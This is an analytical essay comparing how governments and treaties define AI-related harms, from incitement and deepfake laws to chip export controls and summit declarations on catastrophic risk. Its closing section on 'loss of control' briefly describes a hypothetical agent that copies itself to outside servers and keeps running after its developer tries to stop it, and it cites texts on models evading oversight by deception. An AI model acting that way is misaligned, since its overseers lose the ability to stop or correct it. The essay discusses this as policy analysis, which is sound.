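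The strongest agreement on incitement is the Genocide Convention of 1948, which requires its parties to punish direct and public incitement to commit genocide, whatever the medium and whether or not the speaker's claims are true. It would cover a person who posts a chatbot's call to massacre a minority. In Geneva, Baerbock named the convention as a guide for AI safeguards.

States agree less about speech that promotes hostility or discrimination without calling for violence. The CCPR Centre's *List of ICCPR reservations* counts 17 states with reservations or declarations on Article 20, including the United Kingdom and the United States, although some of these concern only the clause on war propaganda. In *United States of America CCPR Reservations and Declarations*, the United States rejects any duty under Article 20 to restrict speech that its Constitution protects. That includes most racist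 propaganda, because since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American governments may punish someone for advocating illegal acts only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

The same disagreement explains why the Budapest Convention leaves racist propaganda to an optional protocol. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2003) extends the convention's rules on investigation and cooperation to racist and xenophobic material. It defines this as material that advocates, promotes or incites hatred, discrimination or violence on grounds such as race, colour or ethnic origin. The protocol also includes an offence of denying or grossly minimising genocide.

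The drafters knew that many democracies would find this hard to accept. In the preamble, reproduced in the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime (Additional Protocol)* (2003), they promised not to affect "established principles relating to freedom of expression" in national legal systems. They also let a state decline to punish material that promotes discrimination without hatred or violence, if victims have another effective remedy. Croatia entered a reservation under this clause, according to WIPO's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*.

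Even with these exceptions, the United States and the United Kingdom have not joined the protocol, although both belong to the Budapest Convention. Other democracies took many years to join. eucrim's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* lists the protocol as entering into force for Sweden only in 2021 and for Iceland in 2023. In June 2026, the convention's committee was still encouraging members to join, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026).

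These governments have independent courts and cooperate closely against crime, yet they could not agree on when racist speech should be punishable. Disputes over AI-generated content are therefore not only between democracies and authoritarian states. The protocol did let willing countries go ahead without delaying the rest of the convention.

### National laws on false statements

No worldwide treaty makes it a crime simply to say something false. Some national laws do, and the texts of these laws have more in common than the diplomatic dispute suggests.

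| Law | False information it covers | Must the speaker know it is false? | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Criminal Law, Article 291-1 | Invented dangers, epidemics, disasters and police alerts | Yes | Yes, serious disruption of social order |
| Russia, Criminal Code, Article 207.1 | Threats to people's lives and safety, and the official response | Yes | No |
| Russia, Criminal Code, Article 207.3 | The use of the Russian armed forces | Yes | No, but grave consequences increase the sentence |
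| United Kingdom, Online Safety Act 2023, section 179 | Any false message | Yes | No, but the sender must intend non-trivial harm to the likely audience |

All of these offences apply to chatbot-written text, although none of them mentions AI. Besides a lie, the Chinese offence requires disorder, and the British one depends on what the sender intended. Neither would cover the chemical plant article, because the woman believed it.

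China's 2026 cybercrime bill is worded much more loosely. Human Rights Watch lists "disseminating false information" among the bill's vague terms, along with "disrupting online order" and harming the "public interest". Serious violations could bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $725,000) and 15 days in detention. The authorities could also freeze the Chinese investments of foreigners who spread information that "harms the interests" of the government, which could include true reports about corruption as well as false ones.

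The Russian offences show that requiring proof that a speaker knew a statement was false may protect very little. In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison under Article 207.3 for a broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, for which the Russian government denied responsibility. If courts treat a ministry's account as the truth, they can find that anyone who has heard it and contradicts it is "knowingly" lying.

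Russia's other main tool is its 2002 law on extremism, which applies whether or not the content is false. It counts stirring up hatred between social, racial, national or religious groups as extremism even if nobody calls for violence. In 2023 the Supreme Court used the law to ban an "international LGBT movement" that has no members' list or headquarters. The UN Human Rights Committee asks states to define offences such as "extremist activity" clearly, and cites Russia as its example.

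The EU has no general ban on false statements. Under its Digital Services Act of 2022, content is illegal only if another EU or national law makes it so. The largest platforms must still assess and reduce the risks their services create for elections and public debate, which can include disinformation. A platform might change its recommendations or label a post even if the post's author has broken no law.

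In the United States, even this approach is controversial. The Supreme Court refused in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) to treat false statements as a general exception to free speech. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further, recommending that the federal standards institute delete references to misinformation from its framework for managing AI risks. European regulators and the American government therefore disagree on whether misinformation belongs on a list of AI risks at all. (Whether AI systems can persuade people on a dangerous scale is a different matter, since a persuasive message may be true.)

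### Labels for synthetic media

Governments have found it easier to agree that AI-generated images and recordings should be labeled than to agree on which content is false. A label shows that AI made the item, so nobody has to decide whether its message is true.

The EU's AI Act defines a "deep fake" as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Since 2 August 2026, those who use AI to make a deep fake have had to disclose that they did so, according to the law firm VdA. Suppliers of AI systems must also mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way, although those with systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. A voluntary code sets out how to mark output, according to the law firm Cobalt.

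China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, take a similar approach, requiring a visible or audible notice and a hidden mark in the file's metadata. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to tell users about AI-generated content. South Korean election law is stricter and bans campaign deepfakes altogether in the 90 days before a vote. The ban would cover the faked election confession discussed earlier if it were part of a campaign, but it might also cover obvious parody, and banning parody is harder to justify under the Covenant.

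Article 8 of the Council of Europe's AI convention asks parties to adopt transparency measures, including measures to identify AI-generated content. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a US-led resolution on AI that encourages watermarking and labelling. The resolution is not binding and the convention leaves the details to each party, so states agree on the general approach but do not yet have a common standard.

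Someone who fakes a confession to swing an election will not label it as AI-generated, and hidden marks can disappear when people copy or edit a file, so a missing label does not show that content is authentic. Labelled content may also be accurate, as when a charity uses a synthetic voice to read out a correct flood warning. A duty to label is useful mainly for honest users and large companies. Making it a general crime to produce unlabelled content would be a mistake, because the charity could then be punished for leaving the label off an accurate warning.

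### "Information integrity"

The UN's broadest statement on false content is in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. In its section on "information integrity", governments call access to relevant, reliable and accurate information essential. They promise to cooperate against misinformation, disinformation and hate speech "in a manner consistent with international law", and to support media literacy and independent media. They also ask technology companies to develop safeguards for AI-generated content, including labels and watermarks.

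The compact never defines information integrity. Most of the measures it promises arguably do not need a definition, since a government can teach schoolchildren to check a source without banning anything. The omission matters more when a government uses the term to justify a restriction. Integrity could mean that nobody has tampered with a document, which is close to cybersecurity, or that the public believes the right things, which is close to the broad sense of information security. Because the text does not specify which, a government could move from the first meaning to the second without amending it.

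The United States and Russia have objected for different reasons. Trump's January 2025 executive order on free speech accused the previous administration of using "misinformation" and "disinformation" as a pretext for infringing protected speech. The compact uses both terms, although the order concerned American officials and not the UN. Russia objected on sovereignty grounds to outside interference in how it governs. It tried to add a paragraph to the Pact for the Future that would have kept the UN out of matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but the General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. Replacing the word "integrity" with a synonym would not resolve either objection.

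### Where a shared definition is realistic

Sexual images are the best candidate for a shared definition. The victim is usually identifiable, and a court can decide most cases from the picture, the person's age and evidence of consent. Banning such images also gives a government little power over its critics. For adults, negotiators could close the gap in Article 16 of the Hanoi Convention by borrowing the EU's elements: a realistic image of an identifiable person, sexual content and no consent. Fully synthetic pictures of children would be harder to agree on, because some states have kept the right not to criminalize such pictures.

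States could also agree on a definition of synthetic media, based on how an item was made and whether it would pass as authentic. China and the EU already require similar labels for such media. But the definition should be used to require labels, not to define a crime, since a synthetic recording can be harmless or even accurate.

States could agree on a definition of incitement limited to violence. The Genocide Convention has shown for decades that this is possible for the gravest case, incitement to genocide. The racism protocol shows that support drops quickly when drafters add discrimination or the denial of past crimes.

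States cannot realistically agree on a general definition of harmful falsehood. At most, China, Russia and the United Kingdom might all accept an offence of knowingly inventing an emergency in a way that endangers people, such as by issuing a fake evacuation order. Even then, investigators in one country would have to rely on another country's courts to determine whether the emergency was real, and few European governments would trust a Russian court to do that after the Yashin case.

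## Violated rights, foreign dominance and exclusion as AI harms

Governments attribute much harm to AI even when the systems work as intended and nobody publishes anything forbidden. Such harm therefore leaves no evidence like a faked nude, which the woman depicted can show a court. Governments disagree about who suffers it. European governments think first of people whose rights a public body or company has violated. China and Russia would add states that depend on another state's technology, and many developing countries worry most about not having the technology at all.

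### The person with a high risk score

Suppose a tax office uses a program to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud, and the program gives foreign nationals higher risk scores. Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and drove many of them into debt. The Council of Europe's AI convention is meant for such cases, because discrimination by nationality can violate people's rights and a tax office is a public authority. The harm falls outside both cybersecurity and the offences in the Hanoi Convention, because nobody broke into a computer or published false news.

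Article 16 of that convention requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The tax office would have to document and monitor the risks and, where appropriate, consult the people affected and test the program before first use. Governments must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. Under Article 14, a parent the program flagged should receive enough information to contest the decision and have an authority to complain to.

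The convention does not create its own court, and its parties instead report to a conference of the parties on what they have done to implement it. A parent who wanted a judgment from the European Court of Human Rights would have to rely on the older European Convention on Human Rights.

The protection is weaker if a bank uses the same program to screen loan applicants. Each party must address the risks that companies create, but it may do so either by applying the convention's obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The drafters gave parties this choice after the United States and some other governments resisted binding rules for companies.

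An intelligence service that uses the program to score travellers may be entirely exempt from the convention on national security grounds. The service must still respect international human rights law, so the exemption does not make discrimination lawful. But a traveller who misses a flight because of a high score could not use the AI convention to demand an explanation, and the government that runs the service is the first to judge what national security requires. A broad, rights-based definition of harm can therefore still leave out some of the most serious violations.

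Only a fairly small group of governments has so far signed the convention containing this definition of harm. Ten parties signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United States, then under President Biden. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and a year after it opened for signature no signatory had ratified it. States that took no part in the drafting, such as China, can join only by invitation after it enters into force.

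### The state that depends on foreign technology

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's 2009 agreement listed the use of a dominant position in the information space as a threat. China applied the idea to AI in October 2023, when Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, and the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. In both complaints the injured party is a state, whether or not any person is harmed.

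Chinese diplomats have repeated the complaint at the UN, though not often. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026) examines 794 speeches and other documents from China's UN mission in 2024 and 2025. It quotes a September 2024 speech in which Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that AI must not become a tool for "maintaining hegemony or pursuing dominance". In a December 2024 speech to the Security Council, Ambassador Fu Cong objected to "small circles" of countries, to decoupling and to broken supply chains.

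The two scholars then counted how often a passage on AI also dealt with another theme. Of 412 such overlaps, 165 were with development and only seven with hegemony and the West. The count depends on how they sorted the passages, since a complaint about supply chains could count as economics rather than hegemony, but sorting alone can't explain such a wide gap. At the UN, China speaks about AI mainly as something poorer countries should have, and much less as a weapon of American power.

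China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, has the same emphasis. Respect for sovereignty is among its principles, but most of its thirteen points concern cooperation on matters such as computing infrastructure, data, standards, energy and training. Premier Li Qiang was blunter in his speech at the conference, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies and naming the shortage of AI chips as an obstacle.

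Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. (Asia Times's count of 28 partners probably leaves out China.) According to the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), the organisation aims to bridge the AI divide by supporting countries of the Global South, and its principles include sovereignty and equality. The conference also called for action on the "unfair distribution of power" in AI. The statement mentions workers' rights and equal rights for countries, but not human rights. That wording suits a government that wants AI harms to be defined as harms to states, although the participants did not negotiate the statement line by line.

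BRICS, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, has taken up a milder version. Its members agreed to set up an AI study group to exchange information and work on a governance framework with broad consensus. In a statement on AI from their Rio summit in July 2025, BRICS leaders defended each country's right to regulate the technology and develop its own. They had little room to go further, because the members include the United Arab Emirates, which is building large data centres with American companies.

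Other governments hedge in the same way, since a country that depends on two suppliers has less to fear from either. Tanner and colleagues record that in June 2026 Kazakhstan, a party to the 2009 agreement, joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Kazakhstan's president was in Shanghai for Xi's speech a few weeks later.

The United States also worries about dependence when China is the supplier. Trump's July 2025 executive order on exporting American AI made it US policy to reduce international dependence on adversaries' AI technologies. Washington and Beijing therefore agree that dependence on foreign AI can be dangerous, and each recommends its own products as the solution.

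### Export controls on chips

American controls on AI chips are the hardest test of whether harm can be defined as dominance. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. It argued that China was using such technology to modernise its armed forces and commit human rights abuses. On this account, the controls are a safeguard that also protects Chinese citizens under surveillance. China called the controls protectionist and brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization that December. The United States replied that the organisation was not the place to settle national security questions.

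One part of the Chinese complaint is easy to support. CFG, a European think tank, notes in its submission to the UN dialogue on AI that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that AI runs on, that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of one essential type of machine, and that Nvidia controls most of the market for AI processors. It adds that these companies answer neither to the state that uses a model nor to the state that trains it. That claim is too strong, since the US government uses export controls to decide where Nvidia may sell, but a Chinese university that needs processors has no such influence.

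China has also complained that Nvidia's exports may contain hidden functions, the same complaint made in the 2009 agreement. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The two sides could in principle settle this dispute by having engineers examine the chip.

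Dependence is more difficult, because selling and refusing to sell can both count as domination, and if both do, an exporting country has no way to comply with a rule against it. A refusal leaves Chinese companies short of processors, which Beijing calls obstruction, but it also gives them a reason to develop their own and become less dependent. Sales have the opposite effect. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, which is close to the 2009 agreement's complaint about keeping other countries dependent. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Chinese authorities have discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that Washington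 allows.

The American description also has a weakness, because if a chip is dangerous in the hands of the Chinese military, a payment to the US Treasury does not make it safer. Defenders of the sale could reply that the best chips were still restricted, and that a safeguard need not block chips that a rival could soon make itself. They may be right, but the decision then depends on commerce and competition as well as safety, as China has maintained since 2022.

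China also uses controls of this kind. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, citing national security. In October it announced that the rules would also cover some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, then suspended that extension for a year as part of a truce with Trump. China dominates rare earth processing at least as thoroughly as the United States and its partners dominate AI chips. A definition of harm that covered Nvidia's chips would have to cover rare earths too, and it isn't clear that Beijing would accept that.

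A narrower rule might avoid the problem by forbidding states from suddenly disabling an AI service that another country's essential services already use. A state could not, for example, order a company to switch off the model that dispatches a foreign city's ambulances. Such an act would happen at an identifiable time and leave identifiable people worse off. The damage would also be a loss of availability, which every government counts as harm when a hacker causes it. The United States would probably still object, because it would lose a means of enforcing sanctions.

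### The country without AI

Most governments could not dominate anyone with AI. Tanner and colleagues cite a finding by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. All other countries share the remaining 10 percent.

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions in 2024 that address this gap, and both passed without a vote. The United States led the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development, in March. It has the longer list of dangers. Improper or malicious design and use of AI could, among other things:

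- widen digital divides between and within countries
- reinforce inequality and bias, and lead to discrimination
- undermine information integrity and human rights, including privacy
- make accidents more likely and add to the threat from malicious actors

The resolution also calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law.

In July, China led the second resolution, on international cooperation in building AI capacity. It focuses on developing countries' lack of the skills, infrastructure and influence to benefit from AI, and proposes training, shared knowledge and technical help. It refers to human rights and to safe and trustworthy AI, but does not dwell on how an AI system might injure someone. It also encourages a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which China can read as a criticism of export controls and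 the United States can read as a criticism of Chinese subsidies.

Neither resolution covers military AI, since both define their subject as systems "in the non-military domain". The same boundary applies to the UN's newer dialogue on AI. Donmez reports that in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said AI "does not respect that line", because the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. The same facial recognition program may serve a police force and a military drone, but these texts address only the police use.

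China and the United States co-sponsored each other's resolutions. This was easy to do because neither text is binding or requires a government to sell chips, pay for data centres or withdraw AI systems. Each text also includes something the other side wanted. The American one lists the digital divide as a danger, and the Chinese one affirms human rights. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło found that China's UN mission presented the consensus on its resolution as proof of the country's leading role in AI governance. The consensus may show only that no government found enough in either resolution to be worth opposing. Leaving out military AI removed the most likely reason for opposition.

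### What governments said in Geneva

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Scientific Panel in one resolution, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session of the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Assembly did not reach consensus on the panel's 40 members, whom it approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe voted in favour. The United States objected to the UN's role in governing AI, so the vote is weak evidence of which harms governments recognise.

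The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first.

Respondents to the form in the Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) could select up to four priorities from the themes in the Assembly's resolution. They were choosing topics for action, not identifying the worst harms, so their answers don't show that governments care more about getting AI than about its dangers. A finance ministry in a poor country may fear an AI-assisted attack on its payment system and still ask for training first, because without trained staff it can't detect the attack. Respondents also chose to take part, and governments of developing countries are the majority at the UN.

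Governments' statements in Geneva show a clearer division. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compared them and found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Türkiye, Japan, a group of states promoting AI capacity-building, or the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay asked for AI grounded in international human rights law. The paper concludes that a rights-based approach divides governments, and that universal access is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

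The conclusion about the Group of 77 is more convincing than the one about Japan. Japan signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, so its silence on human rights in a short speech can't mean that it rejects them as a basis for governing AI. The Group of 77's silence is stronger evidence of opposition, because its members have to agree on a joint statement and evidently did not make human rights one of its points. But they may have had other priorities.

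The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, reproduces the four "areas of emerging convergence" they observed. The co-chairs discuss risk briefly, writing that countries should weigh AI's opportunities against its risks, and that persistent divides in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. They use the word "harms" only for children, whose protection they place under human rights. None of the four areas covers foreign dominance. The fourth is only that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

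Children are a sensible choice because governments already agree about some of the worst things that AI can do to them. For everyone else, the co-chairs found shared concern about risk but no shared list of risks. They acknowledge in their summary that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold negotiations on "common understandings" of priority areas in connection with the second session in New York in May 2027. Those understandings would be the dialogue's first conclusions that governments themselves have agreed on.

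### Is exclusion a harm or an unfair share?

In the ordinary sense, a harm leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, usually because of something another person did. A rural clinic may lack the AI software that a hospital in a rich country uses to read X-rays, but its patients are no worse off than they were before the software was invented. The clinic probably lacks it because of unreliable electricity, a small budget and too few trained staff. On this view of harm, the clinic has a good claim to a larger share of AI's benefits, but AI has not harmed it.

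Those who call exclusion a harm reply that some countries do lose something they had. If foreign companies replace a call centre in Manila with AI, the staff lose their wages, and the Philippines may get none of the new profits. A country without access to AI may also be more exposed to other people's use of it, as when a small bank cannot afford the tools to stop automated intrusions. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* on the Geneva session describes both the benefits and the harms of AI as unevenly distributed between North and South. Exclusion can also mean having no say. IT-Online notes that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least influence on the rules.

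These complaints are serious, but in most of them exclusion worsens another harm rather than being the harm itself. The call-centre workers are harmed by unemployment and the bank by an intrusion. Having no say in the rules is an injustice, but it can be remedied by including those left out in the negotiations, without deciding what counts as damage. Deliberate exclusion is the exception. If one government prevents a clinic in another country from buying software the clinic could have afforded, there is an act, a responsible party and a loss. Whether the act was justified is then the same dispute as the one over chips.

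The distinction affects what an agreement can do. Exclusion would not work as an element of a crime, because a prosecutor would usually have nobody to charge. It could not trigger a duty to notify other states, because a lack of computing power is not a single event. But it can be a reason to spend money. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports calls in Geneva for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, none of which requires a finding of fault.

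Climate negotiators faced a similar problem when vulnerable countries asked for help with "loss and damage" from global warming. Rich countries feared that paying would amount to admitting liability. The decision that accompanied the 2015 Paris Agreement therefore ruled out using the agreement's article on loss and damage as a basis for liability or compensation, but in 2022 governments agreed to set up a fund. The comparison makes the AI case look somewhat stronger than it is, because emissions cause physical damage and the clinic has suffered none. Still, it shows that governments can pay for a remedy while disagreeing about whether anyone did wrong. Donmez reports that in July 2026 Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, described a proposed UN fund for AI as a way to narrow the digital divide but said it was too early to discuss figures.

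## Catastrophic misuse and loss of control: how far states already agree

Governments that disagree about online speech and chip exports describe the worst dangers of frontier AI in fairly similar words. Four dangers recur in texts from China, the EU, the United States and the AI summits: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation. States are close to a common understanding of the weapons and cyberattack dangers. They also use the same phrase, "loss of control", but may mean different things by it. They agree on very little about manipulation.

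### The four risks

An AI model helps with a biological or chemical weapon when it gives someone knowledge or practical guidance that makes the weapon feasible for them to make. For example, it might tell someone with a year of laboratory training why their culture of a dangerous bacterium keeps dying, which they could otherwise have learned only from an experienced colleague. Officials often group these weapons with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides this risk into a hazard (a model with the relevant abilities), an event (someone releases the agent) and a consequence (mass injury and death). An agreement could require tests for the hazard long before there is an event to punish, but it could hardly ban the abilities outright, because they are also useful in medical research.

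A cyberattack counts as a frontier risk when AI lets people attack with a speed, scale or skill they could not otherwise reach, for instance by finding unknown flaws in the software of many power companies at once. The cloned-voice fraud discussed earlier would not meet this definition.

Loss of control means that AI acts outside human direction. It can be sudden or gradual, and Chin treats these as separate risks. A sudden loss might begin when an agent copies itself to outside servers and keeps working after its developer tries to stop it. A gradual loss might take years, as ministries and banks hand over decisions until nobody there remembers how to make them, which leaves a government with no single event to report.

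Large-scale manipulation means using AI to change what many people, or a few powerful ones, believe or do, through deception or messages tailored to each person. It overlaps only partly with the falsehoods discussed earlier. According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists the other three dangers (CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour) as areas of consensus, but not manipulation.

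There is also no common threshold for "catastrophic". Chin's examples are several million deaths or severe disruption to the social and political order. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An AI-assisted attack that killed 10,000 people would far exceed California's threshold but fall far short of Chin's figure. The reference to political order is riskier in a treaty than a numerical threshold, because a government could apply it to a protest movement that used AI to organise.

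### What governments have signed and published

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. Britain, the host, did not invite Russia.

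In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two severe risks in enough detail for engineers to start designing tests. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed the Paris summit declaration in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Russia did not sign the texts from the first three summits.

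National and regional texts go into more detail. A Chinese standards committee published version 2.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 as guidance, not law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The American AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, is a policy statement.

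| Text | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Large-scale manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Concern about "biotechnology" | Concern about "cybersecurity" | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | AI may amplify disinformation |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Meaningful help to non-state actors | Not one of the two severe risks | Evading human oversight, including by deception or self-replication | Not one of the two severe risks |
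| Paris, 2025 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Risks to "information integrity" |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| China's framework 2.0, 2025 | Losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | AI that makes attacks easier to automate | AI escaping human control | "Cognitive" risks, including interference in other countries |
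| EU code, 2025 | CBRN attacks or accidents | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | People unable to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour |
| US Action Plan, 2025 | CBRN weapons and explosives | A national security risk of frontier models | Mainly a research problem | Not named as a frontier risk |

The declarations from the French and Indian summits, which have the most signatures, name almost none of these dangers. Both hosts wanted their summits to deal with investment and access to AI, and a host has a great deal of influence over the first draft, so the omission doesn't show that governments stopped worrying about the dangers. The most recent summit text on catastrophic risk that both the United States and China signed is the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. Its phrase "issues of control" is vague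 enough to include minor failures, such as a chatbot ignoring an instruction about tone.

American policy on loss of control has also changed since Bletchley. President Biden's October 2023 executive order covered models that could evade human control or oversight through deception. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his Action Plan focuses on weapons and cyberattacks. By autumn 2026, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was mentioning uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible subject for talks with China, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

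Two of the four dangers also came up when the UN's Scientific Panel introduced its first report, just before the Geneva dialogue of July 2026. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called information integrity "the core of the battle". Both interviews appear in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The two statements are compatible, but a government could quote either one to support its own view of which harm is most urgent.

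Agreement is firmest on biological and chemical weapons because states banned them long before AI was a concern. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, also obliges every state to have laws against non-state groups making or acquiring such weapons. Negotiators therefore don't need a new definition of a biological weapon, but they must decide how much help from AI is too much, given that people can already get some help from sources such as library books. The Seoul ministers used the word "meaningfully", which is usually interpreted by comparing people who have the model with similar people who have only the internet. Governments have not agreed on how large the difference must be.

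### Studies that compared the documents

Zeng, Klyman, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this overlap more systematically in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*. They extracted the risks described in eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and in 16 company policies, then sorted them into a four-level scheme with 314 categories at the lowest level. The four top-level categories were system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

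The scheme is mainly useful for finding differences between policies that fall under the same general heading. For example, two governments may both restrict "harmful content", but one means only child abuse images while the other also means criticism of the state. The scheme is out of date as a record of current policy because its American material included Biden's executive order, which has been revoked.

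In *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground between American and Chinese views of AI risks and ways to govern them. They read more than 40 government and company documents from the two countries in the original languages, and coded them using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI governance texts. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including algorithmic transparency, system reliability, the participation of many kinds of organisations, and the use of AI to improve safety.

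This is good evidence that American and Chinese officials could hold a sensible conversation about testing, but weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, since reliability matters as much for ordinary apps as for frontier models. The study also predates China's framework 2.0, which deals with loss of control at length, and the American Action Plan, which mostly does not address it.

Chin makes a shorter comparison of official frameworks. An American text he cites describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI without prescribing a list of risks. A Chinese one separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its applications, and divides the latter into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The EU names its four systemic risks directly. Help with biological weapons might appear under "real-world risks" in one text and under its own heading in another, so counting matching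 headings would understate agreement on this risk, and it could easily overstate agreement on manipulation.

### Whose control?

The phrase "loss of control" doesn't specify who loses control, or of what, so coders who find it in an American and a Chinese document may record a match even if the documents mean different things. The Chinese term, *shikong* (失控), literally "lose control", is equally unspecific. In the table above, China's framework applies the idea both to people losing control of AI systems and to authorities losing control of knowledge about weapons. If an obedient chatbot gives a terrorist a recipe for nerve gas, for example, a government has lost control of dangerous information even though the AI system is still under control.

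To take a less extreme case, suppose a company publishes a model that anyone can download, and dissidents run it on their own computers to write and translate banned articles. The model does what its users tell it to, so humans have not lost control of it. But a government that understands control as its own authority over the technology might still consider this a loss of control.

Related Chinese terms add to the uncertainty. *Kekong* (可控, "controllable") appears in many official phrases about safe AI, but *zizhu kekong* (自主可控) usually means that China itself controls a technology and doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. A chip is "controllable" in this sense if the United States cannot cut off its supply. This usage reflects the old complaint about technological dominance and has nothing to do with an AI agent resisting its operators.

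Chinese usage is often quite clear, however. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to stay under human control. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on the coming talks with Washington by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television), describes incidents that the two countries should report. It uses *shikong* next to a word for "escape", and both words refer to the model. Western diplomats would also be wrong to assume that every Chinese mention of control is about censorship.

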